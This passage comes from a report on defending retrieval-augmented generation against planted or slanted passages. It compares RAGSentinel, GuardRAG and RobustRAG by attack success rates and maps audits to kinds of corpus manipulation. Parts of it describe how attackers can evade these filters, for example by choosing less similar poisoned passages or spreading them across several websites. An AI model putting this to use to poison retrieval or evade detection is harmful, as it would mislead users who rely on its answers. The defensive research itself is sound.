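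Newer defences use agreement in different ways. *RAGSentinel* (2026) removes passages that deviate from the majority, so it too needs that majority to be honest. On a disputed subject it might also remove a genuine minority view. Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, take nearly the opposite approach and treat very close agreement as suspicious. Their system retrieves ten passages, drops near-copies, and groups the rest by the similarity of their embeddings. It then scores every group of three or more:

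$$S = r \cdot \log(m+1) \cdot \frac{1}{\sigma}$$

Here *r* is the group's similarity to the question, *m* is the number of passages in the group, and σ is their average distance from the group's centre. (The published formula adds a tiny constant to σ to avoid division by zero.) The system removes the group with the highest score, which will be relevant, large and tightly packed.

The figures below show how often the attacker's false answer appeared in tests with Llama-2-13B, an older model. The ranges cover three collections of questions. ReliabilityRAG, a 2025 method, weighs how reliable the retrieved documents are.

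| Defence | Three of ten passages planted | Five of ten planted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68–74% | 77–87% |
| RobustRAG | 20–33% | 62–76% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 12–18% | 30–48% |
| GuardRAG | 3–12% | 2–8% |

RobustRAG's protection mostly disappeared with five poisoned passages, as expected from its design. With GPT-4o, which was already harder to mislead, RobustRAG gave no clear benefit at either level. GuardRAG looked for similarity among the poisoned passages, which was easy to see with five of them, so it did not need most of the passages to be clean.

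With only one or two planted passages, GuardRAG has no group of three to remove. When the researchers replaced copies of correct passages with paraphrases, it removed over a third of the genuine documents, and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. An attacker who knew the defence and chose less similar passages got the false answer into 23% of responses. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) objects to filters in general because they assume that a system can spot poison before it writes the answer, and attackers can adapt their text until it no longer can.

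Jiao and colleagues tested factual questions with false answers, but Wu and Saxena deliberately varied the evidence and style of their one-sided passages, so those passages might not form a tight group. An operator could instead limit how many retrieved passages come from any one publisher, which would stop a single website from supplying them all. An attacker with several websites could get around the limit, and finding the links between those websites would again require account analysis.

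### Which changes remain uncovered

The next table matches the audits to the four kinds of change. It assumes that the audit has the access it needs.

| Audit | False statement | Emphasis or wording | Omission | One-sided true statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking single items | Often, if a reliable reference covers the fact | Rarely | No | No |
| Stance across a topic | Only if it shifts the average | If many passages move the same way | Only if it shifts the average | Yes, for large shifts on well-covered topics |
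| Accounts and timing | If linked accounts made the change | Same | Same | Same |
| Version history | Shows the change | Shows the change | Shows the change | Shows additions, but has no earlier version of a new document |
| Answers with and without a source | Yes, if the answer changes | By comparing the two versions | Only by restoring the text | Yes, with enough questions |
| Tracing from a reported answer | Yes, in most tests | Unlikely | No | Unlikely |
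| Separate answers (RobustRAG) | Limits the harm from a minority of passages | Little help | No, and may add omissions | Untested |

Only account analysis and version history cover all four columns. Neither establishes that a change is unfair, but both reduce the amount of text someone has to read. Audits that measure slant or influence can then help decide whether the remaining text matters. An auditor could investigate the Halvery Dam case this way without a detector that works on 10 million passages. They might start with accounts that have edited text about several of the operator's dams, list everything those accounts removed, and test whether restoring it changes a model's answers.

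This combination misses some changes. If a database overwrites its documents and keeps no log, auditors can't find an omission by comparing versions. The best substitute is to check the documents against an agreed list of essential points, such as a drug's serious warnings. A slant that predates the earliest copy is equally hard to find.

A company that publishes accurate but selective articles under its own name leaves no hidden accounts, false claims or deletions for an audit to find. Deciding whether to limit such articles requires human judgment about what a fair set of sources should contain.

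Statistical audits also work poorly on subjects with few passages. If a database has a dozen passages on a regional charity, no test of average stance will detect a modest shift. A person who knows the subject could read all twelve in an hour, but only if something drew attention to that charity.
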